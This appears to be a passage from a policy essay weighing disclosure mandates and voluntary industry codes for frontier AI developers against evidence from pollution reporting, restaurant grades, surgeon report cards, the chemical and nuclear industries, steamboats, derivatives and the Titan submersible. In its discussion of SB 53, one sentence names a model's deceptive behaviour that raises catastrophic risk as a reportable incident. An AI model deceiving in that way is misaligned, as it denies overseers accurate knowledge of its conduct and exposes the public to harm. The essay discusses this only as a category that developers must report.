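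Disclosure also depends on how readers interpret silence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested a simple disclosure game in the laboratory. People with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it wasn't, and many recipients were not suspicious enough of silence. The finding applies to players without repeated feedback, which makes it more worrying for AI, because a reader who isn't suspicious enough of a missing biology result may get no feedback for years, and that feedback could be a catastrophe.

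CLS Blue Sky Blog describes another exception, when a firm does not know what its audience wants. AI companies write for several audiences. A high score on a hacking test might attract security customers and alarm legislators, so a company unsure which of them is reading may leave the score out.

The record so far fits the table better than the original argument. In the latest Stanford-led transparency index, most companies were still far less open than IBM. Some of them may have nothing terrible to hide, but their readers evidently don't penalize silence enough to make them disclose. Sellers in other industries also fail to disclose as the theory predicts. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of research on how sellers reveal quality, examines why, and whether the law should therefore compel them to disclose.

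### When compulsory disclosure works, and why it often doesn't

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Fung, Graham and Weil studied eighteen American and international disclosure policies and concluded that such policies are frequently ineffective or counterproductive. The information was often incomplete, hard to understand or irrelevant to the people who received it. In their account, a policy succeeds if the information is accurate, the rules keep ahead of firms looking for loopholes and, above all, the policy focuses on what ordinary citizens need.

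In a later article with Weil as lead author, they add that good formats make comparison easy, as a car's fuel label does by showing how the car performs against others. Some policies improve over the years because a constituency forms to defend them or because companies find that disclosure gives them a competitive advantage, while others decay as firms learn to game them. Partial disclosure can also do damage. For example, hospitals that must report some aspects of patient safety may let the unreported risks grow. An AI company that publishes only its biology and hacking results would have a similar incentive to neglect whatever it doesn't publish.

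Weil and colleagues also say when governments should use a tool other than disclosure, for example when no agreed measure exists, when nobody can explain the risk clearly, or when the agency in charge lacks the capacity to oversee the system. They suggest standards where policymakers want firms to adopt particular safety practices, and bans where people's varied responses would leave an unacceptable hazard, as with mercury in food. Catastrophic AI risk fits several of these descriptions fairly well. But a binding standard needs agreed measures too, and the lack of them is one of the better arguments for starting with disclosure.

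Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, are much more hostile. The two law professors found several hundred disclosure statutes in California, Michigan and Illinois, surveyed the research on whether such duties work, and concluded that they generally fail. Lawmakers have to pick the right information, firms have to interpret the duty and assemble the facts, and recipients have to read, understand and use them. With so many steps, all of them seldom go right. Ben-Shahar (2014) goes further in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, writing that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good."

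Ben-Shahar and Schneider mainly criticize the standard forms given to laypeople facing an unfamiliar choice, such as a mortgage or prostate surgery. Few people choosing a chatbot will read a 150-page system card, but security researchers, specialist reporters and officials will, some of them as part of their jobs. Shen and colleagues, who accept much of the case against consumer disclosure, recommend designing disclosure rules for intermediaries like these. So Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument about overloaded consumers, the most persuasive part of their case, mostly doesn't apply to AI safety reports.

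Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that disclosure can crowd out stronger protection, because lawmakers who have passed a disclosure rule feel they have dealt with the problem. This fits what happened in New York, which dropped the duty to hold back high-risk models as its RAISE Act moved towards California's text, although the duty might not have survived anyway. The two authors also warn that disclosure can weaken existing protections. A court may strike out an oppressive contract term if the seller hid it, but a seller who handed over the required form can say that nothing was hidden. An AI developer might try a similar defence after an accident by pointing to the page of the system card that warned of it, though this would be a poor answer to a victim who had never used the model.

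### Reports as evidence for later law

One defence of disclosure relies on legislators and officials, rather than customers and investors, to read the reports and use them to write better rules. Ziosi et al. make this argument for SB 53 in the Carnegie report of November 2026. External cost is less of an obstacle here, since a legislature, unlike a buyer, can take into account the harm to everyone.

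*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes the general argument that a lack of evidence about AI risks is no reason to delay rules meant to produce it. It lists fifteen objectives for such rules, including risk assessments by independent outsiders. California's approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both that report and the Carnegie one, so the defence comes partly from someone who helped design the policy.

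*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* draws its main lesson on transparency from tobacco. The companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, while their public statements stressed uncertainty. The report says it does not attribute the same motives to AI companies. Its chronology also suggests that public evidence does not always lead to prompt or strong regulation. Studies linking smoking to lung cancer appeared in the 1950s, and a 1954 study by the American Cancer Society found a death rate 52 percent higher among smokers. The first regulation of the industry came in 1966 and required only a one-line warning on the packet, in wording the companies had lobbied for in place of a stronger version. Publishing the companies' secret files might well have brought regulation sooner, but lawmakers had good public evidence for about a decade before they acted, and the rule they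 adopted was weak.

So the defence makes a prediction that could prove wrong. Reports that omit what lawmakers most need would be evidence against it. Singer and Phillips-Robins, who are sympathetic to SB 53, saw some risk of this as soon as the bill passed. Developers have to report an incident only if it caused death, injury or catastrophic harm, or if a model's deceptive behaviour materially increased catastrophic risk. That is a much higher bar than in earlier drafts, and developers might not have to report a model that broke into a computer system but hurt nobody. A year later, the Carnegie report still listed better incident information among California's needs.

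The defence would also be weaker if legislators kept learning the important facts from victims, leaks and journalists, and the official reports came later or added little. It would be weakened most if, as with tobacco, the reports showed a serious danger and the rules did not change. A provision in a later law that clearly responds to a company's disclosure would support the defence.

From 2027, the California Department of Technology must report every year on whether SB 53's definitions of a frontier model and a large developer need updating. The reports cover only who falls under the law, but they give the legislature a regular occasion to review the rest of it. They also provide dates for judging the law, which are useful because its defenders can always answer that the evidence is still coming in. If several reports go by, serious incidents accumulate and the duties on developers do not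 change, it will be hard to keep describing SB 53 as a first step.

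## What publication rules and industry codes achieved in other industries

For decades, governments have made firms publish figures on pollution, hygiene and injuries, and several industries have written their own safety codes. Economists have measured some of the results. Pollution and accidents often fall for reasons unrelated to any disclosure law, so the more convincing studies compare firms that had to publish with similar firms that did not, or firms that joined a code with firms that stayed out.

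### Toxic emissions

Since 1987, American factories that handle large amounts of listed toxic chemicals have had to report how much they release. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures in a database called the Toxics Release Inventory. The reporting rule does not limit emissions, so it can reduce them only if readers or the firms' own managers react to the figures.

The economist James Hamilton found in 1995 that shares in the reporting firms had done worse than expected when the first figures came out in 1989. Konar and Cohen found in *Information As Regulation* (1997) that the firms whose shares had fallen most on the day of publication later cut their emissions by more than others in their industries.

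Firms often do better after a very bad year even without pressure from investors, so the simplest explanation, that investors punished bad news and managers responded, may be incomplete. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox's study of chemical firms, uses the same inventory and found that the worst performers improved fastest the following year. King and Lenox note that this may partly reflect chance, since a firm with an accidental release one year will look better the next if it doesn't have another.

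Between 1988 and 1999, reported emissions fell by about 40 percent. It is hard to say how much of this the inventory caused, because no record of toxic emissions existed before it, so the earlier trend is unknown. Chemical plants also faced binding rules under the Clean Air Act, which required them to match the technology of the cleanest plants in their category for 188 of the pollutants in the inventory. Bui's *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* reports that most of the earlier evidence came from share prices, and uses plant-level data on oil refineries to examine whether disclosure caused the reductions at all.

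Some of the reported fall may also not have been real. Firms supply the figures themselves, and a factory has to report a listed chemical only if it uses more than 10,000 pounds of it a year. If it cuts its use from 10,500 pounds to 9,900, its entry disappears, although it may release almost as much as before. Firms also make mistakes on the forms. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that a plant whose output had fallen by a fifth might enter the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

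Even so, the inventory provided specific figures that newspapers and house buyers used. Campa (2012), in *Press and Leaks*, studied 25,523 plants and found that those with more newspapers nearby got more coverage of their emissions. After the EPA expanded the reporting in 1998, news coverage of the new data lowered the prices of homes within half a mile of the largest polluters, but not of homes further away.

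### Restaurant grades

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station aired hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens over three evenings. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display a hygiene grade in the window, and the rule took effect in January 1998. County inspectors had already been scoring the restaurants for years, so the rule was close to a pure test of the effect of publishing the results.

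In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie followed 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998, using inspection records and confidential sales-tax data. The average hygiene score rose from about 75 percent to about 90, but they attribute an improvement of only about 5 percent to the grade cards. Before the cards were introduced, a restaurant's hygiene score made no difference to its revenue. Afterwards, restaurants with an A earned 5 percent more on average than they would have with a B.

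Higher scores could simply mean that inspectors had become more generous. To rule this out, Jin and Leslie looked at hospital admissions for food-borne illness and found that the cards had reduced them by 20 percent.

The cities within the county adopted the rule at different times, which also allowed a comparison between compulsory and voluntary publication. Inspectors issued the same cards everywhere, but restaurants in cities that had not yet adopted the rule could choose not to display them. Hygiene improved almost as much in those cities as in the ones where display was compulsory. This fits the theory that customers assume the worst of a firm that discloses nothing, but the owners may have improved hygiene because they expected the rule to reach their city soon, as it did in most cases.

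Later research has cast doubt on the hospital result. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, point out that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history hit Southern California before grading began. Illness then dropped sharply across the region in 1998, including in counties that had not changed their grading. They add that a few outbreaks account for most of the admissions, so a study covering only a few years can easily find an effect that isn't there. Better designs avoid that problem but can fail to detect even a large effect, so this criticism doesn't show that the cards had no effect on health.

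Jin and Leslie (2019) replied in the same journal that the fall in illness still appears when they compare Los Angeles with central and northern California. It is not statistically significant when Los Angeles is compared with the rest of Southern California. That would make sense if the Los Angeles rule had also made kitchens cleaner in neighbouring counties. But Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, question whether grading in one county could have cut illness by a fifth across the whole region at once.

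The findings on scores and revenue are better supported. Diners saw a single letter grade when choosing where to eat, and restaurants had a financial reason to want a better one. Leslie doubted that the approach would work everywhere. He told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) that people want different things from a health plan, so one grade would mean different things to different customers, and that plans might start focusing on meeting the grading criteria. Both problems seem likely with AI models, which people use for many more purposes than they use restaurants.

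### Publicity for workplace dangers

In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing a press release whenever it fined an employer at least $40,000. A workplace fined $41,000 was probably much like one fined $39,000, but OSHA issued a press release only about the first.

*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this cutoff to study how the press releases affected other workplaces. Those that could see a competitor or neighbour in the press complied better with safety rules and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. According to Safety+Health's *Regulation by Shaming*, the agency sent the releases to local media and trade publications, so they reached people who knew the employer or worked in the same industry.

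Johnson's evidence suggests that employers were trying to avoid a costly reaction from their workers. The American Economic Association warns in its summary of the research that the effect may weaken as unions lose power and local newspapers struggle. AI companies depend heavily on a small number of skilled staff, so their employees' reactions should matter. But an OSHA press release reports a violation that a government inspector has found and punished. The closest parallel in AI would be an announcement that California's Attorney General had fined a developer for a misleading system card.

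Mine safety records can be used to test whether it matters where information is published. The Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law passed after the 2008 crash, requires mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to include their safety records in their financial reports, although these records were already public elsewhere. *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines under this rule with mines whose owners were not registered.

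The rule reduced safety citations per inspection hour by about 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent, according to Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, a commentary on an earlier version of the study. Productivity also fell, which was a cost to the owners but makes the safety gains easier to believe, since a mine that had only tidied up its paperwork would have had no reason to produce less. Share prices and mutual-fund holdings suggest that investors became more aware of safety once the records appeared in documents they already read.

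The mine study is encouraging for disclosure because the law changed so little. But the mine disclosures had advantages that AI reports lack, since government inspectors had already written the citations and injuries can be counted.

### Surgeons and their sickest patients

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing report cards on coronary bypass surgery that showed how the patients of particular hospitals or surgeons fared. The report cards were meant to lead patients to choose better surgeons and the other surgeons to improve.

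A surgeon can also lower his published death rate by avoiding sicker patients. Suppose that 80 of his 100 patients have a 1 percent risk of dying and 20 have a 10 percent risk. His expected death rate is 2.8 percent. If he turns away the 20 sicker patients, it falls to 1 percent, although he operates no better than before. A report card can adjust for how ill the patients are, but the adjustment will miss some of what a surgeon sees when he examines them.

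*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) used national data from Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, to examine how providers in the two states responded to the report cards. Hospitals there performed fewer bypasses on severely ill patients and used less effective treatments that the report cards did not cover, according to a summary by the University of Bristol. One benefit, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients*, was that a larger share of the sicker heart patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped for difficult cases.

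Dranove and colleagues concluded that, on balance, the report cards led to more spending on care and worse health, especially for sicker patients. They limited this conclusion to the short run, and a state could presumably improve its adjustments with experience. Still, publication did harm even though a state government oversaw it and the report cards measured an outcome patients cared about a great deal. An AI developer has more ways to improve its results than a surgeon does, since it chooses the tests as well as the cases.

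### Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 percent to 14 percent. Because most people did not distinguish between companies, a careful firm could do little about this alone. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association therefore adopted a code, Responsible Care, and made it a condition of membership.

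The code listed more than 100 management practices but set no required levels of safety or pollution. Members had to have a programme for reducing waste, for example, but King and Lenox note that a scheme to save office paper could have met that requirement. Chief executives signed a yearly assessment of their own company's progress, which no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and when King and Lenox wrote, around 2000, the association had never expelled a member for failing to follow the code.

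AI safety frameworks resemble this code, except that California can penalise a large developer for breaking its own.

To find out whether the code reduced pollution, King and Lenox used Toxics Release Inventory data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, since the inventory includes both phosgene, which has been used as a chemical weapon, and food colouring. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and line of business would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that amount.

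Large, well-known firms and firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to join the code. Members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, partly because few firms joined or left during the period. They are cautious about claiming that the code slowed improvement, but more confident that the code did not speed it up.

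The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half in those years. A typical member could have published a truthful report showing a large improvement, and readers could not have told from it that firms outside the code were doing as well or better.

King and Lenox suggest that membership may have served as a smokescreen, making careless firms look careful and helping a firm argue after an accident that it had followed accepted practice. The code was originally meant to protect the industry's reputation, which a trade association can do by changing opinions without changing emissions. King and Lenox also raise a milder explanation for the figures, which is that members may have reported their emissions more fully than other firms and so looked dirtier at the start than they were.

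The code's effect is also hard to measure because firms chose whether to join. If they joined because they expected to have trouble cutting pollution, the code might look useless even though it was helping them. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger addressed this by looking at each firm's other plants. If, for example, local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining the code costs the company less. Its Louisiana plant then becomes more likely to belong, even though that plant faces no new pressure, so its pollution can show the effect of membership itself. The method fails if Dow uses what it learned in New Jersey to clean up Louisiana, but their statistical checks found no sign of that problem.

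An early version of their study covered 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001. After adjusting for size, members' plants did not reduce their pollution relative to comparable plants, and in several variants of the analysis their toxicity-weighted air pollution rose by 7 to 9 percent. The version published in 2013 covered 3,278 plants, and the estimated effect of membership was a 15.9 percent increase in pollution. Pollution across the sample was falling by 4 percent a year, so if that estimate is right, joining the code offset about four years of progress.

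The same code seems to have prevented accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimate that membership reduced accidents by 2.99 a year for every 100 plants, or 69.3 percent. When they matched members with similar non-members, the reduction was only 0.66 per 100 plants, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Even the smaller reduction would save $180 million a year.

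A plausible reason for the code's opposite effects is that an explosion wrecks the firm's own plant and injures its own workers, whereas most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people. Firms that share good practices through a code will probably adopt those practices when they save money. AI developers may likewise do more voluntary work on reliability than on protecting outsiders.

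Responsible Care became stricter in 2005, when it made certification by an independent third party compulsory, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. King writes in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his work with Lenox played a direct role in improving the programme. That work depended on a disclosure law whose inventory covered both members and non-members. King and Lenox say a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries.

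### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear operators also wrote a code after a disaster. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in which operators inspect one another's plants. King and Lenox compare INPO with Responsible Care and cite a 1994 book on the institute by Joseph Rees, who judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents.

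INPO had several advantages over the chemical code. It had fewer members, and government regulation limited the competition between them. It also had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". When King and Lenox wrote, INPO had twice passed its assessment of a plant to the commission, which could then do its own inspection. In one of those cases, the commission ordered a shutdown. Insurers also applied pressure.

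Publication contributed little to this. Other operators carried out the inspections, so the people judging the evidence knew how a reactor should run. The operators also had a strong interest in one another's safety, since another meltdown could have turned the public against every reactor in the country.

Rees's favourable verdict on INPO lacks a comparison like King and Lenox's. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that in concentrated industries nearly every firm tends to adopt a code at the same time, which makes its effect hard to isolate. The NRC also regulated the same plants throughout, so nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to INPO. Frontier AI is concentrated too, so a code that every leading developer joined would be just as hard to evaluate.

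Few of INPO's other advantages apply to frontier AI developers, which compete fiercely and have no regulator with the NRC's power to shut them down. They share INPO members' fear that one firm's disaster will damage the rest, but Responsible Care began with the same fear, and that fear alone did not make its members cut pollution faster.

### How much safety a threat can buy

In 1998 the economists Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli described the role of the regulator's threat with a simple model. In the model, a binding rule would cost a firm an amount *C*, and the government will impose it with probability *p* if the firm does nothing. The firm's expected cost from doing nothing is then *p* × *C*, so it will accept any voluntary promise that removes the threat and costs no more than that.

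If a firm faces a 30 percent chance of a rule that would cost it 100, it will spend at most 30 to avoid the rule. It may well spend less, because the outcome also depends on bargaining. A regulator who can insist on terms may get the full 30, while a government that badly wants an agreement to announce may get very little.

A voluntary promise can still be a good deal for the public. Firms usually start with the cheapest improvements, so 30 percent of the cost may buy more than 30 percent of the safety. If costs rise with the square of the protection, half of the rule's protection costs a quarter as much as all of it, and 30 percent of the full cost buys about 55 percent of the protection (the square root of 0.3). The public would then get 55 percent of the protection for certain instead of a 30 percent chance of all of it.

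This bargain lasts only while the firm has a reason to keep it. Suppose the firm makes the promise, the bill then fails, and the chance of a rule drops to 5 percent. Keeping the promise is now worth only 5 to the firm but may still cost 30. Lobbying has a similar effect. If the firm can spend 10 to reduce the chance of a rule from 30 percent to 10 percent, its total expected cost is 20, which is less than the 30 it would spend on safety work.

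A threat of regulation gives each firm less reason to act when it applies to a whole industry. Suppose ten equal firms would each face a cost of 100 if a rule passed, and each firm's effort lowers the chance of the rule by 3 percentage points. That effort is worth 30 to the industry but only 3 to the firm that makes it. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, describes this as a basic weakness of self-regulation, since one firm's failure often harms the whole industry and each firm is tempted to rely on the others. A few large firms may still find the effort worthwhile because they have the most to lose. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite later theoretical work by Dawson and Segerson in which enough firms make the effort to prevent the rule, while the rest benefit without contributing.

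The veto of SB 1047 presumably lowered the risk to AI companies of doing nothing about safety, and the prospect of a new Congress may have raised it again. If the threat of legislation motivates voluntary safety work, that work should shrink or grow with the risk. It may not, because developers have other reasons to care about safety, including the beliefs of their staff and founders. But a government that relies on voluntary promises while ruling out legislation removes one of the main reasons for companies to keep those promises.

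### Which of these features AI reports have

In an account for the Tuck School of Business, King writes that effective codes have outside pressure to discipline members and clear, impartial checks on compliance. The disclosure studies point to two other features, a simple measure and readers who can act on it. There are too few cases to be sure which features are essential, and the Toxics Release Inventory may have had some success even though firms supplied the figures themselves.

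AI safety reports partly have some of these features. In mid-2026 they were more like a Responsible Care self-assessment than a restaurant's posted hygiene grade.

| Feature | Where it was present | Where it was missing | Do AI reports have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simple measured number | Restaurant grades; injury counts at mines | Responsible Care, which listed practices without setting levels | Mostly no. Cards contain many scores, but each company chooses its own tests |
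| An outside source of data | County hygiene inspectors; OSHA; mine inspectors | Responsible Care's self-assessments before outside certification | In part. Outside groups test some models, but usually need the developer's cooperation |
| Little scope for gaming | Citations at mines, which government inspectors issue | Surgeons' report cards, which rewarded avoiding sick patients | No. The developer sets the thresholds and decides how hard to test |
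| Readers who can act | Diners; workers; investors in mines | Responsible Care, where outsiders could not easily tell good members from bad | In part. Business customers can switch and staff can object, but most potential victims have no say |
| A credible threat | INPO, with the NRC behind it | Responsible Care, which expelled nobody | Weak. California can fine a developer for false statements or for breaking its own framework, but cannot refuse to allow a release |

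## Industries that raced ahead without a regulator

Firms wrote the Responsible Care and INPO codes after disasters. Other industries grew quickly before they had either such a code or an authority that could stop them. Steamboats, private derivatives, the Titan submersible and self-driving test cars all caused serious harm without either safeguard. Commercial human spaceflight has done better so far, although Congress has deliberately exempted it from most passenger-safety rules. The cases can be compared by what competition rewarded, what firms disclosed, who could have stopped them, and whether the rules that followed worked.

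### Steamboats

Mississippi steamboats made money by carrying more people on more trips, so crews kept the fires burning at landings to avoid losing time raising steam again. But before about 1850 the pump that fed water to the boilers usually ran off the main drive shaft, so it stopped when the boat did. The water level fell, the fire weakened the exposed metal, and the boiler could burst. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, report that explosions happened overwhelmingly at or near docks. They cite an estimate of about 3,270 deaths nationwide between 1816 and 1848.

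Engineers did not know why boilers burst. One popular theory was that the water broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen exploded. The Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to find out the cause. Between 1831 and 1836 its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved several of the theories. By 1836 Congress had fairly good evidence, as well as a draft law from the researchers that included technical standards and a pressure test.

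In April 1838 the steamboat Moselle exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. That July, Congress passed *An Act to provide for the better security of the lives* (1838), which left out nearly all of the institute's technical advice. It required owners to have their boats inspected every year and their boilers every six months, and to post the boiler certificate on board "for the information of the public". The certificate gave the boiler's age and the inspector's opinion that it was sound and fit for use. The law did not define "fit", and the owner paid the inspector five dollars.

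Mashaw (2008), in *Administration and "The Democracy"*, a history of early American regulation, explains why this system of boat inspection failed. District judges appointed the inspectors, but often lived far from the ports and knew little about the applicants. A boat passed through many districts, so its captain could pick the most lenient inspector, and the inspectors competed for the fees. Passengers couldn't tell from the certificate whether an inspection had been careful.

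The law also relied on punishment after the fact. Crew members whose negligence killed someone faced up to ten years' hard labour. In civil suits, a burst boiler counted as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. Prosecutors brought only eighteen cases in the first decade and won nine convictions. Six of those convicted later had their penalties cut or cancelled. Few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to pay. By 1842 insurers had stopped covering losses from boiler explosions, so they had little reason to press owners to take more care.

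Some of the rules Congress wrote for steamboats were mistakes. It required iron rods or chains instead of rope for steering, found that they made the boats hard to handle, and repealed the requirement in 1843. It also told crews to open the safety valve whenever the boat stopped, which in some circumstances may have caused explosions. Anyone who worries about regulating a new technology too early can fairly cite these examples, although Congress had better advice and didn't take it.

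The encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* reports that seven explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before Congress acted again. The new law paid inspectors a fixed salary and sent the owners' fees to the Treasury. Inspectors could board without notice, and they licensed engineers and pilots. Every year they had to test each boiler with water at one and a half times its working pressure. Captains could no longer avoid a repair order by going to another district, because inspectors there could not relax it. Passenger steamboats that had not met the law's requirements could not get a licence. Nine supervising inspectors met at least once a year to write further rules as they learned what went wrong.

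The inspectors reported 315 deaths in the five years after the law, against 1,571 in the five years before. Mashaw warns that the earlier number came from newspapers, which in the late 1850s counted nearly twice as many deaths as the inspectors did. Even if the earlier number is halved, deaths fell by 60 percent while traffic was growing. The Waterways Journal's *Subchapter M Is the Latest in a Series of Marine Regulatory Systems* (2018) gives a smaller fall, of about a third over eight years. Scientific American complained in *Steamboat Accidents* (1853) that a great many accidents had happened since the law took effect, and repeated its earlier view that everything depended on the quality of the inspectors.

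Langlois and his co-authors offer a better test because they count explosions per million miles travelled by passengers and crew. That rate had already fallen by 93 percent between 1825 and 1851, from 0.080 to 0.0056. They then estimated each law's effect, controlling for the trend, the age of the fleet and crowding on board. The 1838 law had no measurable effect. After the 1852 law, explosions were about 65 percent lower than those other factors would predict (the estimated coefficient is −1.049 on a logarithmic scale, and e^−1.049 ≈ 0.35).

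| Year | Explosions per million person-miles, predicted without the 1852 law | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1853 | 0.0095 | 0.0022 | 77% lower |
| 1856 | 0.0064 | 0.0013 | 80% lower |
| 1860 | 0.0037 | 0.0022 | 42% lower |

The narrower gap in 1860 fits Mashaw's reading of the paper, that the law sped up an improvement already under way. The estimate probably overstates the law's effect, because better equipment also spread around 1850, including glass water gauges and pumps that worked while the boat was docked. The paper is a first draft and has no comparison group of boats the law didn't cover.

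John Burke's *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966) tells this story as one of an unregulated industry that kept failing until the public demanded federal control. Langlois and colleagues object that the industry was getting steadily safer all along. They suspect that research did more than the rules, and note that in 1849 the government printed 10,000 copies of a report explaining why boilers burst. That report was also a kind of publication, but its readers could fix a boiler and might die if they didn't. Langlois and colleagues' evidence still favours the 1852 law's inspectors over the 1838 law's posted certificates.

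Some Western steamboat owners pressed for the licensing of engineers. Langlois and colleagues suggest that licensing may have removed the temptation to hire unqualified ones. An owner who pays more for a good engineer loses business to a rival who doesn't, unless the law requires both to hire one. Inspection still failed to prevent some disasters. In April 1865 the Sultana, which could legally carry 376 people, took on more than 2,000, and its boilers exploded near Memphis, killing over 1,100.

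### Derivatives after 2000

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of wheat (Congressional Research Service, *Introduction to Derivatives and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission*, 2025). Some trade on public exchanges, while others are private deals between two parties, called over-the-counter derivatives. One important kind is the credit default swap, in which the seller collects a regular fee and promises to pay if a borrower defaults.

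Competition rewarded sellers who ignored unlikely losses. Suppose a firm sells protection on $1 billion of mortgage securities for 0.1 percent a year. It earns $1 million a year but could owe up to $1 billion if the securities fail. A rival that sets money aside for that loss has to charge more or earn less, so it looks badly run as long as house prices rise.

Brooksley Born warned about this market while she chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) from 1996 to 1999. Despite her warning, Congress passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act in December 2000. According to Berger (2022), in *Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000*, the act let what it called sophisticated parties make these trades outside existing law. The article *From bombs to boons* traces the decision to a change during the 1990s in how people understood derivatives and financial risk. The exemption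 had some justification, since banks and insurers can judge a contract better than ordinary savers can, but it took no account of people outside the contracts, who also bore losses.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, financial firms disclosed a good deal to their investors, but outsiders could not see who owed what to whom. In August 2007, the head of the unit that sold credit default swaps at the large insurer AIG told investors that he could not imagine a reasonable scenario in which it would lose a dollar on them. He may well have believed it. In September 2008 the government had to rescue AIG, eventually committing about $180 billion. AIG did have a supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw its parent company throughout but was ineffective and did not stop the swaps business.

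Congress set up the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission to investigate the causes of the crisis. In its 2011 report, the majority called the 2000 law a key turning point. Born, whose own warning had gone unheeded, sat on the commission and helped write the report (Born, 2013). Four of the ten commissioners dissented. In *Derivatives and the Legal Origin of the 2008 Credit Crisis*, Stout (2011) goes further than the majority and calls the law the main cause. Gensler (2010) testified as the CFTC's chairman that derivatives played a central role among many causes.

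Stout's claim seems too strong, because careless mortgage lending would have caused heavy losses anyway. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that the exemption let AIG sell protection it could not pay out on and left the CFTC unable to intervene.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 brought most of the swaps market under regulation. Many standard contracts now go through clearing houses, which stand between buyer and seller and collect collateral from both, and firms must report their trades to central databases. This probably makes another AIG less likely, though the evidence is weaker than the comparison available for steamboats. The collapse of the investment firm Archegos in March 2021 exposed a gap. Archegos had built huge hidden positions through swaps with several banks, and its collapse cost them more than $10 billion. Firms did not have to report that type of swap to a database until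 that November.

### The Titan submersible

OceanGate, an American company, sold places on dives to the wreck of the Titanic. Its submersible had a carbon-fibre hull, which was lighter than the usual titanium or steel and made it practical to carry five people. Makers of deep-diving submersibles usually have an independent body, called a classification society, check the design against published rules. OceanGate chose not to, and argued publicly in 2019 that bringing outsiders up to speed on each new idea would hold back innovation.

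OceanGate relied on its own monitoring system, which recorded strain and noise in the submersible's hull and was supposed to warn of trouble. On a dive in July 2022 the people aboard heard a loud bang, and the strain readings changed afterwards. In June 2023 the hull imploded and killed all five people on board, including the chief executive, Stockton Rush. A Coast Guard board listed the company's failure to investigate such anomalies among the causes, according to Professional Mariner's *Titan report calls for stronger oversight of submersibles*. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded in *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) that OceanGate's analysis of its own data was flawed. The company had evidence of damage nearly a year before the implosion, but no outsider was responsible for reviewing it.

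Titan's window was rated for 650 metres, but the submersible repeatedly dived to about 3,800 metres, according to The Jerusalem Post.

OceanGate disclosed that its submersible Titan was experimental, and passengers signed waivers that mentioned death and stated that no regulator had approved the vessel. But passengers could not judge what the lack of approval meant for the hull's safety, and OceanGate's own account was reassuring.

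OceanGate's director of marine operations raised safety concerns in 2018, lost his job and complained to OSHA, the workplace-safety agency. OSHA did not properly follow up on the complaint, according to The Maritime Executive's *USCG Finds Glaring Failures on Sub Titan, Calling Implosion "Preventable"* (2025). More than thirty specialists drafted a letter that year urging OceanGate to seek classification, but they had no power to require it. Titan dived in international waters, and OceanGate called its customers "mission specialists", a label that helped it avoid the rules for passenger vessels.

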